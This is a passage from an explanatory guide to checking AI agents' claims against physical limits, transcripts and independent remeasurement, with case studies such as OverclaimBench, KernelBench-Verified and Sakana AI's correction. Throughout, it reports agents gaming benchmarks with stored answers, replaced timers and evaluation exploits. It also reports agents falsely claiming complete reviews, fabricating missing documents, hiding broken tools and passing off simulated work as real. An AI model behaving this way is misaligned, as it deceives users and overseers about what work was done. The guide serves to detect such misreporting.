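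The same reasoning works for energy. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 at its peak performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so the training would use at least about 24 kilowatt-hours. A large laptop battery holds about 0.1 kilowatt-hours. If an agent reports that it trained such a model on a laptop on one battery charge, the training would have needed more than 200 times the energy in the battery, even if the laptop were as efficient as an H100.

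### Impossible speeds in tests of AI-written programs

Developers now use agents to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a GPU. The aim is speed, so anyone testing these agents has to be able to recognise false speeds. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench from 235 kernel-writing tasks drawn from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the best time the hardware allows. Their software calculates this time for each task with the formula above. One task moves about 126 million bytes and performs 427 operations per byte. A B200 GPU could move the data in 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the bound is 0.06 milliseconds.

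The benchmark then scores each kernel by how close it comes to the bound:

> S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the kernel's measured time, T_SOL is the bound, and T_b is the time of a baseline, an earlier version to beat. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A kernel measured at 40 microseconds would score 1.25, above the maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the bound as a reason to check the kernel for cheating and review the bound itself.

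They review the bound because it can be wrong. Their software uses the size of the data but not the values, so it misses legitimate savings, for example when the data contain many repeats. Hari and colleagues describe an extreme case from KernelBench, an older test of the same kind. One task is to multiply two grids of numbers, keep only the largest number in each row, subtract the average of what remains in that row, and apply a function that turns zero into zero. The average of a single number is that number, so the subtraction always gives zero, and the right answer is zero for every input.

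Agents often discovered this and wrote kernels that passed the correctness test by outputting zeros without multiplying anything. Hari and colleagues concede that one could call this a valid optimisation, but they dropped the task because it did not test what they wanted to measure. A time bound based on the multiplication would have been wrong here, because no correct program has to multiply. A lower bound has to be based on the least work that any correct method needs, which may be less than the obvious method uses.

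In their test of agents on 59 KernelBench tasks, Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the bound, a margin that allows for measurement noise. They used the bound for 16-bit arithmetic so that a kernel would not look suspicious just for using the faster format. The check flagged few kernels, because most of the kernels that cheated were not fast enough to break the bound. The researchers caught those mainly with a language model that read the code alongside a description of the work it should do.

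Lin and colleagues also relied mainly on other checks. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, after tests during the run and a language model's review of the code. The most common trick, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions, and 100 moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not cover. A further 67 repeated the stored-answer trick, saving the right answer during the correctness test and returning it during the timed runs. A cheating kernel only has to appear faster than its competitors, so its reported time can still be physically possible.

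### The Prothean Systems case

A company called Prothean Systems announced it had surpassed artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It asked researchers to verify its work but had not published the code they were supposed to use. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer known for testing databases, examined the company's posts, white paper and website, along with some other code that was public.

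The main claim was 100% accuracy on "all 400 tasks" of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, in 0.887 seconds. That is 2.2 milliseconds per puzzle, which is suspiciously fast but doesn't refute the claim. The 49 GB language model above couldn't write a single token on one B200 in that time, but a 3 GHz processor completes more than six million cycles in 2.2 milliseconds, and a program with stored answers would need far fewer.

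The number of tasks does refute the claim. Kingsbury pointed out that ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks, along with 1,000 training tasks that Prothean had described as nonexistent. The benchmark's organisers also keep two hidden evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, which bring the evaluation total to only 360. The older ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public evaluation tasks, and Prothean's instructions directed researchers to that benchmark's repository to download a file that did not exist. The figure of 400 may have come from there, in which case the claim would be about a different and easier test.

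The white paper also describes a way of storing data in a tree, a structure in which items called nodes branch out from a single root. The height of a tree is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. Prothean's formula for the height is φⁿ/√5, rounded to the nearest Fibonacci number, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Kingsbury takes n to be the number of nodes. A tree with n nodes can have a height of at most n − 1, because a path through all n nodes has n − 1 links.

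| Nodes | Height according to the formula | Greatest possible height |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 55 | 9 |

Kingsbury's example is a tree with six nodes, for which the formula gives a height of eight. A tree of that height needs at least nine nodes. The formula gives possible heights for two, three and four nodes, so someone who tried only the smallest cases could miss the error.

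Prothean also defined a "transcendence score" to measure the quality of its system. The formula amounts to taking a weighted average, A, of four quantities and then calculating the score, T, from it:

> A = (5C + 5(1 − M) + 6N + 4P) / 20
>
> T = A × φ mod 1

C, N and P are ratings between 0 and 1 for handling complexity, "neural emergence" and recognising patterns. M is a compression ratio, where lower is better. "Mod 1" means only the part after the decimal point counts. As Kingsbury observed, the score rises as the ratings improve, reaches 1, and then starts again from zero. If C and N are 0.6, M is 0.4 and P is 0.65, the average is 0.61 and the score is 0.987. If P improves to 0.70, the average rises to 0.62 but the score drops to 0.003. A system with perfect ratings would score 0.618, less than the 0.809 for a system with an average of 0.5.

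This depends on multiplying by φ before taking the remainder, the usual left-to-right order in programming. If the remainder of φ is taken first, the score does rise steadily, but it never exceeds 0.618, which is the score for perfection in either order.

Another list in the white paper shows why a reader should try more than one interpretation. It gives nine stages of compression, which reduce the data by 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 2%. These add up to 113%, which is impossible if each percentage refers to the original size. If each stage instead reduces what the previous one left, 27% of the data remains, which is possible. But Prothean also promised a system that "remembers everything". No method can shrink every possible file and still restore each one exactly, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so at least two different files would compress to the same file.

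Kingsbury read the code of the company's online demonstration and watched its network traffic to find out what the software did, which arithmetic could not show. Instead of nine stages, he found a single call to a free compression library based on a method from 1984. A feature for connecting two concepts by meaning calculated their similarity from the lengths of their names, so "cat" and "dog" would score the same as "cat" and "tax". A supposed safeguard for "every operation" searched the text for three patterns, such as email addresses. The demonstration was supposed to use "no servers", but it sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database in response to one question.

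Kingsbury inferred from the writing style and the code's change history that language models had produced most of the project. Neither kind of evidence can establish this, and a person could have made the same mistakes. The refutations hold either way, because they depend only on what the company published.

### Possible numbers that nobody measured

If the constructed line read "All 12 modules certified safe in 40 minutes", it would pass every test in this section but have no more evidence behind it. Invented figures may often fall within physical and arithmetic limits, because a model learns from text in which most reported times are realistic. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that a number is genuine.

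Hari and colleagues' results include a false average speedup that a reader could not have ruled out from the hardware's limits. With one set of tools, the kernels that GPT-5.2 wrote appeared to run 5.34 times as fast as the standard software on average. After the researchers removed the kernels that cheated, the average fell to 2.85. According to their bounds, the hardware allowed an average speedup of up to 7.46 on the same tasks, so both figures were possible. Speedups can also shrink when someone measures them again under fairer conditions, even without cheating.

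Some reports contain figures that can be checked against each other, such as two processing rates for the same job. If the figures are possible and agree, more arithmetic won't help, but the transcript might. If an agent did spend 40 minutes checking 12 modules, its transcript should contain the commands it ran and their results.

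## Comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did

An agent can act only through tool calls, so a reader can check its report by looking in the transcript for the calls that the reported work would have required. Many coding tools save the transcript on the user's computer, but reading it takes some patience because a long run may contain hundreds of calls.

### Matching claims to tool calls

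The check has five steps:

1. List every action the report claims, one per line. "I read the modules and ran the tests" makes two lines.
2. Beside each action, write down the tool call that would have performed it.
3. Look for that call in the transcript.
4. Read the result that came back.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without record.

It is best to do the second step before opening the transcript, because a long run contains many calls that look roughly right. Listing a folder returns only file names, and a search returns only matching lines. Someone who has already written "open each of the 12 files" is less likely to accept either as proof that the agent read the files.

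A claim is "supported" if the transcript contains the right call and its result agrees with the report. It is "contradicted" if the result conflicts with the report, or if the transcript is complete and contains no call that could have done the work. Any other claim is "without record" and may still be true, because part of the transcript is missing or the claim is too vague to match with any call.

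Suppose an agent has worked on an invoicing program and reports: "I read all 12 modules, corrected the rounding rule in the invoice module and then ran the 48 tests, which all passed. I also backed up the database. A second agent reviewed the change and found no problems." The table compares this report with the transcript, both invented for this example.

| Claim | Call to look for | What the transcript contains | Mark |
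|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 12 modules | A read of each module | Reads of nine modules and no trace of the other three | Contradicted |
| Corrected the rounding rule | An edit to the invoice module | The edit, with the old and new lines | Supported |
| Then ran the 48 tests, which all passed | A test run after the edit | One run with 48 passes, before the edit | Contradicted |
| Backed up the database | A backup command | The command, followed by "permission denied" | Contradicted |
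| A second agent found no problems | A call that starts the second agent, and that agent's own transcript | The call and the reply "no issues", but no second transcript | Without record |

The error about the tests is easy to miss because the transcript contains a run with 48 passes. But the agent changed the program after that run, so nobody has tested the new version. The one supported claim is that the agent made the edit, which doesn't show that the new rounding rule is right.

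### Claimed and actual reading in OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues automated this check for agents' claims to have read a set of files. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each one, the agent reviews a folder, writes a one-page brief, and explains how it scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files to see what an incomplete review would miss.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
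|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service keeps full payment-card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
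| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. Their tools worked, and the prompts contained no pressure or instruction to mislead. Among the proprietary models, the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had room for every set of files, the largest of which took up 76% of it.

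The researchers tested 12 models, eight proprietary and four open-weight. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line software, and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

A program, not a language model, worked out what each agent had read. For each file, it listed the lines that appear in no other file, and it counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines turned up in a tool result. This rule is generous, because one line is enough even if the file has hundreds. When a run left any file untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how the report had dealt with the untouched files, based on the agent's final message, its saved report, and the program's list of touched and untouched files.

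| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either falsely claiming a complete review or not mentioning the files it had missed.

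In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of a payments service, "not a sample", but it had opened only 175. One of the 46 unopened modules contained a planted defect that its review missed.

A report that leaves out what the agent didn't do can be harder to catch, since every statement in it may be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had seen text from only 136 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proof files after opening only 21. "Cross-checked" doesn't correspond to any particular tool call, so a reader who sees such a word should check which files the agent opened.

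An agent's report can also be honest. In one run, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review. The transcript shows that it opened all 74.

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both misled in about 76% of their incomplete runs, but in different ways. Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs and did not mention that the review was incomplete in 1.9%, while the figures for Grok-4.6 were 9.8% and 65.9%. A test that counted only explicit false claims would therefore make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than Fable 5.

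To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, and these don't affect the 80.4%. Repeating the assessments wouldn't reveal an error the judge made every time, such as misreading a certain phrase.

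Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Whether the agent had seen the evidence mattered most. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had fully appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the others.

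An agent may open a file without checking it properly. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some of its reports, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked it line by line. A transcript would support the claim that the model read the proof, but it couldn't show whether the model had compared each step with the rules of logic or had only recognised a familiar argument.

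OpenAI tried to remedy o3's false claims by rewarding models for admitting that an impossible task was impossible. It released the three GPT-5.6 models in the test after introducing that training, but they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The training may still have helped, because the test had no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and the tasks were possible. But any honesty the models learned about impossible tasks did not carry over reliably to long, tedious ones.

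These rates describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made the folders large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally. The agents may also have recognised that they were being tested. If models overclaim more when they appear to be unobserved, the true rates are higher. The files and planted defects are private to keep future models from training on them, so outside researchers need approved access to repeat the exact test.

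### Work passed to subagents

Some agents start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of a task. The main transcript may contain only the request and the subagent's summary, so checking the work requires the subagents' transcripts too. OverclaimBench's software collected these and counted a file as touched if any agent had seen at least one line of it.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks. They told the models to use subagents in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600.

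| Measure | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but reports on the incomplete ones were misleading more often. The figures work out at about 276 misleading reports without subagents (46% of all runs) and 183 with them (31%). The total fell because subagents left fewer gaps to report.

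One possible reason is that the main agent passes on a subagent's summary as fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, warns that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The invented report above has this weakness because "no issues" was only the second agent's own statement.

### Other measurements of false completion

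To test what agents report when a task cannot succeed, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a nonexistent document. When the file reader was broken, the agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake one in 45.0% of cases, without indicating that it was made up. A file with the right name in the right folder is therefore weak evidence of a download. The transcript can show whether the agent downloaded the file or created it, because these are different tool calls.

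GPT-5 never concealed that the document was missing in that study, but in 62.5% of cases it concealed that the file reader was broken. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains the good result. If so, the training's effect varied even between two kinds of impossible task. When the researchers told three of the worst-affected models not to guess and to report any problem, the rate of concealment fell from 64–83%, depending on the model, to 25–50%. The instruction is worth including, but a reader still has to check the agent's report against the record.

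*AgentDecept* (2026) compares 477 task variants that put agents under pressure with matching versions without the pressure. Across nine models, misleading reports were most common when someone in authority gave a directive or when tools or files were corrupt. Longer runs did not consistently contain more misleading reports, so short transcripts are worth checking too.

A transcript shows what an agent did, but users often care more about the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of a database. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs) the closing message claimed success. Agents falsely claimed success in a little under half of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also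 check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one group of tasks included it.

Advani also tested whether other language models could spot the false successes. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. None of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the several prompts tested, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete.

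A simple program that looked at word patterns scored 0.83. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and used on retail tasks, or the reverse, without new training examples. Advani recommends using the program to choose which runs to review, and checking directly against the database when the stakes are high.

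The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because a program had already established which files the agent had seen, so it only had to compare the wording of a report with that list. The five-step check could use a language model in a similar way. A program would extract the tool calls and results, and the model would match the claims to them instead of reading the whole conversation and deciding whether the work looks finished.

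*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600. This percentage is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and it leaves out false reports that fooled the developer, because an episode was counted only if the developer noticed a problem and wrote about it. Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes over time, although episodes in general became less frequent.

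The models' developers acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it more often follows a developer's instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. Companies have little reason to exaggerate faults in their own products, so these admissions are good evidence that the behaviour persists in recent models.

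### One user's account of simulated work

In August 2026, a user of Google's Gemini models posted a complaint about agents that had processed map and depth data, apparently to search for shipwrecks. The user had written a rule forbidding simulated data, but says the agents kept presenting simulations as real work. This is one person's unverified account, and it quotes text the agents wrote but doesn't include their full transcripts. It is still useful because it contains figures a reader can check, followed by a confession.

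One of the agents had reported scanning a collection of 562,290 files, with a total size of 3.06 terabytes, at 28.42 megabytes and 1.10 files per second. Each pair of figures implies an average file size:

> 28.42 MB per second ÷ 1.10 files per second ≈ 25.8 MB per file
>
> 3,060,000 MB ÷ 562,290 files ≈ 5.4 MB per file

The two averages differ by a factor of nearly five. Scanning the whole collection would take about 30 hours at 28.42 megabytes per second but about 142 hours at 1.10 files per second, so the two speeds can't both describe a scan of the whole collection. They could both be right if the agent had measured them on a sample of unusually large files. Such a sample is conceivable, because the same agent reported another scan of 2,785 files totalling 60.56 gigabytes, an average of 21.7 megabytes each. The mismatch is a reason to doubt the reported speeds, but it doesn't prove them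 false.

The user then asked how much of the report was simulated. The agent answered that the file count and total size were real but that the speeds were fixed numbers typed into a test script. It also wrote that it had never scanned the 2,785 files and that about 95% of the reported work was simulated.

The model generated this answer in the same way as the original report, so it is not necessarily more reliable. The question assumed that some of the work was simulated, and a detailed confession is a likely continuation of such a conversation whether or not it is accurate. The model gave no calculation for the figure of 95%. A confession can also include legitimate work. An earlier audit in the same post listed several ordinary test files as simulations, although such files are meant to supply made-up data.

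The five steps can also be used to check a confession. If the speeds were typed in, the number 28.42 should appear in the script. If the file count was real, the transcript should contain a disk command that returned it. The agent also reported processing 13,249 items in 4.13 seconds, then later admitted that a loop had only written out invented results. A reader could check that admission by opening the script and seeing whether it ever reads a data file.

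The user gave the clean-up to another Gemini agent, which soon reported that a large audit was running. When the agent later explained the failure, it said that a command to start the job had returned exit code 0 and nothing else. That code means the command ended without reporting an error, but showing that the audit had begun would take something like a job number or a new log entry. The agent also attributed its mistake to a "happy path" bias. A transcript could confirm that no job number came back, but not that the bias caused the mistake.

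### Tools that link claims to records

Matching claims to tool calls by hand is slow, and several research groups are building software to help. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and turns its transcript into a map. A reader can select a claim in the final report and follow links to the files, commands and tests behind it.

LEDGER builds the map in layers. Ordinary code first copies the transcript and sorts it into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and groups the pieces into phases, such as inspecting data or testing a change. The model also adds labelled links between the pieces, for example to show that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim.

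In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a widely used Python library. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard, and ran a second test. In its final message, the agent reported a single passing run. LEDGER's map showed the two tests separately, so a reader could see that the first covered the main function and the second the safeguard.

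In the other study, an agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because a piece of software was missing. The map linked this error to the repair and the successful second attempt. Someone who read only the final report might not have known about the failure.

The paper presents these two examples as demonstrations and doesn't measure how often LEDGER's links are right, or whether people find more false claims with the map than without it. A language model draws the links, so the map can contain a "supports" link that the evidence doesn't justify. Kim, Miao and Liu call the map an audit aid rather than a source of truth, which is why LEDGER keeps the original records available. They also note that their recording method can miss some tool activity, so a gap in the map may be a failure of the recording rather than the agent.

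These checks assume the record is accurate, but an agent or a person can falsify a transcript, so the records should be kept where the agent has no write access. Some tools also make later changes visible. *Soei* (2026) describes a log in which each entry has a code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry makes all the later codes wrong.

The codes can't reveal that someone has cut off the end of a log, because what remains is still consistent. The checking program in *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore compares the last code with a copy stored elsewhere. It also checks whether the log accounts for every attempt given in the run's receipt, an independent record of how long the log should be. If the information for either check is missing, the program reports that it could not complete the check, rather than counting it as passed. An automated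 release process that relies on the program would then stop, as it would if the check had failed.

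## Repeating the measurement independently

If a performance claim is possible and a record supports it, the next check is to repeat the measurement under conditions the claimant did not choose. A transcript can confirm that an agent timed its new program and measured it running three times as fast as the old one. But the agent usually chose the test data, the old program's settings and when to stop measuring, and any of these choices can produce a speedup that users will never see.

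### Six steps

For a claim that an agent has made a program faster, the procedure is:

1. Fix the task and the version. Write down the program, the size of the data, the machine and the software versions that the claim covers.
2. Choose a fair baseline, which is whatever a competent user would otherwise run, with its ordinary speed settings switched on.
3. Use fresh inputs that the agent has not seen.
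4. Check correctness and speed together, and give no credit for a fast wrong answer.
5. Repeat the measurement and report the spread as well as the average.
6. Keep the test out of the agent's reach, so that it can't edit the test or tune the program to it.

The version matters because a speedup is a ratio of two running times, and a software update can change either one. Suppose a library takes 12 milliseconds and an agent's program takes 6, a speedup of 2. If the next release of the library takes 8 milliseconds, the speedup falls to 1.33 even though the agent's program hasn't changed. Hari and colleagues had this problem when they compared their kernels with an archive that the Japanese company Sakana AI had published about a year earlier. Both teams measured speedups against PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, but Sakana had used version 2.5.1 and Hari and colleagues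 used 2.10. They used Sakana's speedups as published, so the two sets of figures had different baselines.

The fifth step guards against noise. In this invented example, someone times an old and a new program five times each:

| Program | Five times, in milliseconds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 102, 98, 105, 99, 101 | 101 |
| New | 96, 104, 97, 100, 93 | 98 |

The new program looks 3% faster. Whether that means anything depends on the standard error of the difference, which estimates how far the gap between the averages would vary by chance:

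> standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n) = √(7.5/5 + 17.5/5) ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Here n is the number of runs, and s² is the variance of each program's times, which is the sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by n − 1. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors, or about 4.5 milliseconds in this case, is too small to separate from noise. The measured difference is 3 milliseconds, so testing the claim requires more runs.

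An agent that tries 100 versions of a program and reports the fastest time has partly selected for luck. Timing the fastest version again after choosing it removes this bias.

### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, repeated a well-known measurement with a fairer baseline and fresh inputs in *KernelBench-Verified*. They gave seven models the 250 kernel-writing tasks in KernelBench, which Hari and colleagues also drew on, leaving out three whose answer was always zero. Each model made five attempts at each task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel and timed it on an NVIDIA H200 GPU.

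Under KernelBench's usual procedure, kernels written by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under the stricter procedure, they ran 0.88 times as fast, so they took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models' kernels were also slower than PyTorch on average under the stricter procedure.

These averages are geometric means, the usual choice for ratios. If one kernel is twice as fast as the baseline and another takes twice as long, their speedups are 2 and 0.5, and the geometric mean is 1, or no change. The ordinary average would be 1.25, a false gain of 25%.

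Most of the fall came from changing the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips contain circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply grids of numbers much faster than the general-purpose circuits, with a small loss of precision. A PyTorch user can turn them on for ordinary 32-bit numbers by changing one setting, but KernelBench's usual procedure left it off. A model could therefore get a large speedup by writing a kernel that used Tensor Cores, even though any user could have used them without the kernel. Turning the setting on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems. On tasks that chain several operations together, this change alone cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the fresh inputs then lowered it to 0.85.

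The fresh inputs mattered more on tasks with a single operation, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change of baseline. KernelBench normally tests kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested each kernel on four versions of those numbers: unchanged, tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. They counted a kernel only if it passed all four tests.

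Reversing the signs of the test data exposed the most failures. One task was to replace every negative number with zero. The usual test data contain no negative numbers, so a kernel that returns the data unchanged gives the right answer. GPT-5.5 wrote such a kernel, and it appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel did the real calculation for every size of data except the one in the test, so exposing it required changing the values while keeping the size the same.

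The four tests still missed some shortcuts. After both corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each and agreed that six looked suspicious. The researchers inspected those six by hand and judged that four had exploited the test and two were legitimate. These shortcuts disappeared when the researchers had the models write the kernels again without seeing the test inputs. This is good evidence for the sixth step.

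The figure of 0.88 also depends on the test conditions. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. With a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, they were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the chained tasks. The models also could not test and revise their kernels, as an agent could. But the researchers did not compare the kernels with PyTorch's automatic compiler, which they expect would have made the models look worse on the more complex tasks. The result refutes the general claim that these models write faster kernels than PyTorch, but it does not refute a claim that a particular kernel is faster.

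A faster kernel can also be worse in a way the test doesn't measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch. A program that runs twice as fast is not an improvement if it needs more memory than the user's machine has.

### Speedups above 1,000

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported speedups of more than 1,000x on a kernel called Fused MoE, a calculation inside some large language models. Like some kernels in SOL-ExecBench, this one returned stored answers, which passed the correctness check because the testing software reused the same inputs. Fresh inputs in each timed run would have made the stored answers useless.

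The researchers rejected these results and told the agents not to rely on stored results or repeated inputs. If an agent found a legitimate use for stored results, it had to report the time with and without them. The final Fused MoE kernel was 92.68 times as fast as the reference program.

Yet the same paper presents a speedup of 1,101 on another kernel as genuine. The table shows why such a large speedup may be less remarkable than it looks. The reference is a plain PyTorch program, and FlashInfer is an existing library of fast kernels for the same tasks. The last column is the ratio of the other two.

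| Kernel | FlashInfer compared with the reference | Agents' kernel compared with the reference | Agents' kernel compared with FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused MoE | 47 | 93 | About 2 |
| TopK Indexer | 52 | 1,101 | About 21 |
| Sparse Attention | 10 | 181 | About 18 |

Someone choosing software would use FlashInfer rather than the reference program, so the last column is the relevant one. A factor of 21 is still large, and much of it seems to come from a valid shortcut. The TopK Indexer picks the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. If the list has no more than 2,048 items, it can take them all without calculating any scores. The list was this short in 69 of the 128 test cases, but the reference program calculated the scores anyway. A user whose lists are all longer would gain less.

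The size of the number and a passed correctness test are not enough to distinguish the rejected result from the accepted one. An outsider would need to run the kernel on new data, particularly because no person on the team reviewed the agents' code. According to Luo and colleagues, the organisers of a programming contest independently measured the Fused MoE kernel at 1.71 times the speed of FlashInfer, a little below the team's own figure but still a clear gain.

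### Sakana AI's correction

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and improve kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. In the accompanying report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) wrote that the system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. They reported a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x across all 250. For individual operations, the project's web page, also by Lange and colleagues, lists speedups of up to 381x.

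Sakana had looked for cheating before the announcement. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused answers from PyTorch's own run. But the company missed other cases of cheating. A Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels discovered this, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

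Within days, Sakana issued a correction, which Halfacree quotes. The company said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had also found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized to readers for the oversight and said it had since closed many of these loopholes and would revise the paper.

The company had released its kernels along with the claims, so outsiders could examine and run them. If they had seen only the averages, they would have had little reason for suspicion, because a median speedup of 1.52 is unremarkable.

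That September, the follow-up paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how much flawed tasks can add to an average. A newer version of the system had an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 after the researchers excluded the tasks that it could exploit. The system had changed since February, so these figures do not correct the earlier ones. The researchers also ran kernels on data sizes that the system had not optimised for. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed, while those for a block of an image-recognition network stayed fast. A speedup measured at one size therefore does not show that a kernel will be fast at other sizes.

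### A regular-expression engine and the choice of test

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the test is unlike the work people want done. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, for example, the software engineer Dan Luu describes using an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to build a regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as "any word followed by a date". The agent worked for about a month with little supervision. Luu told it not to overfit, meaning it shouldn't tune the program to its test at the expense of other uses.

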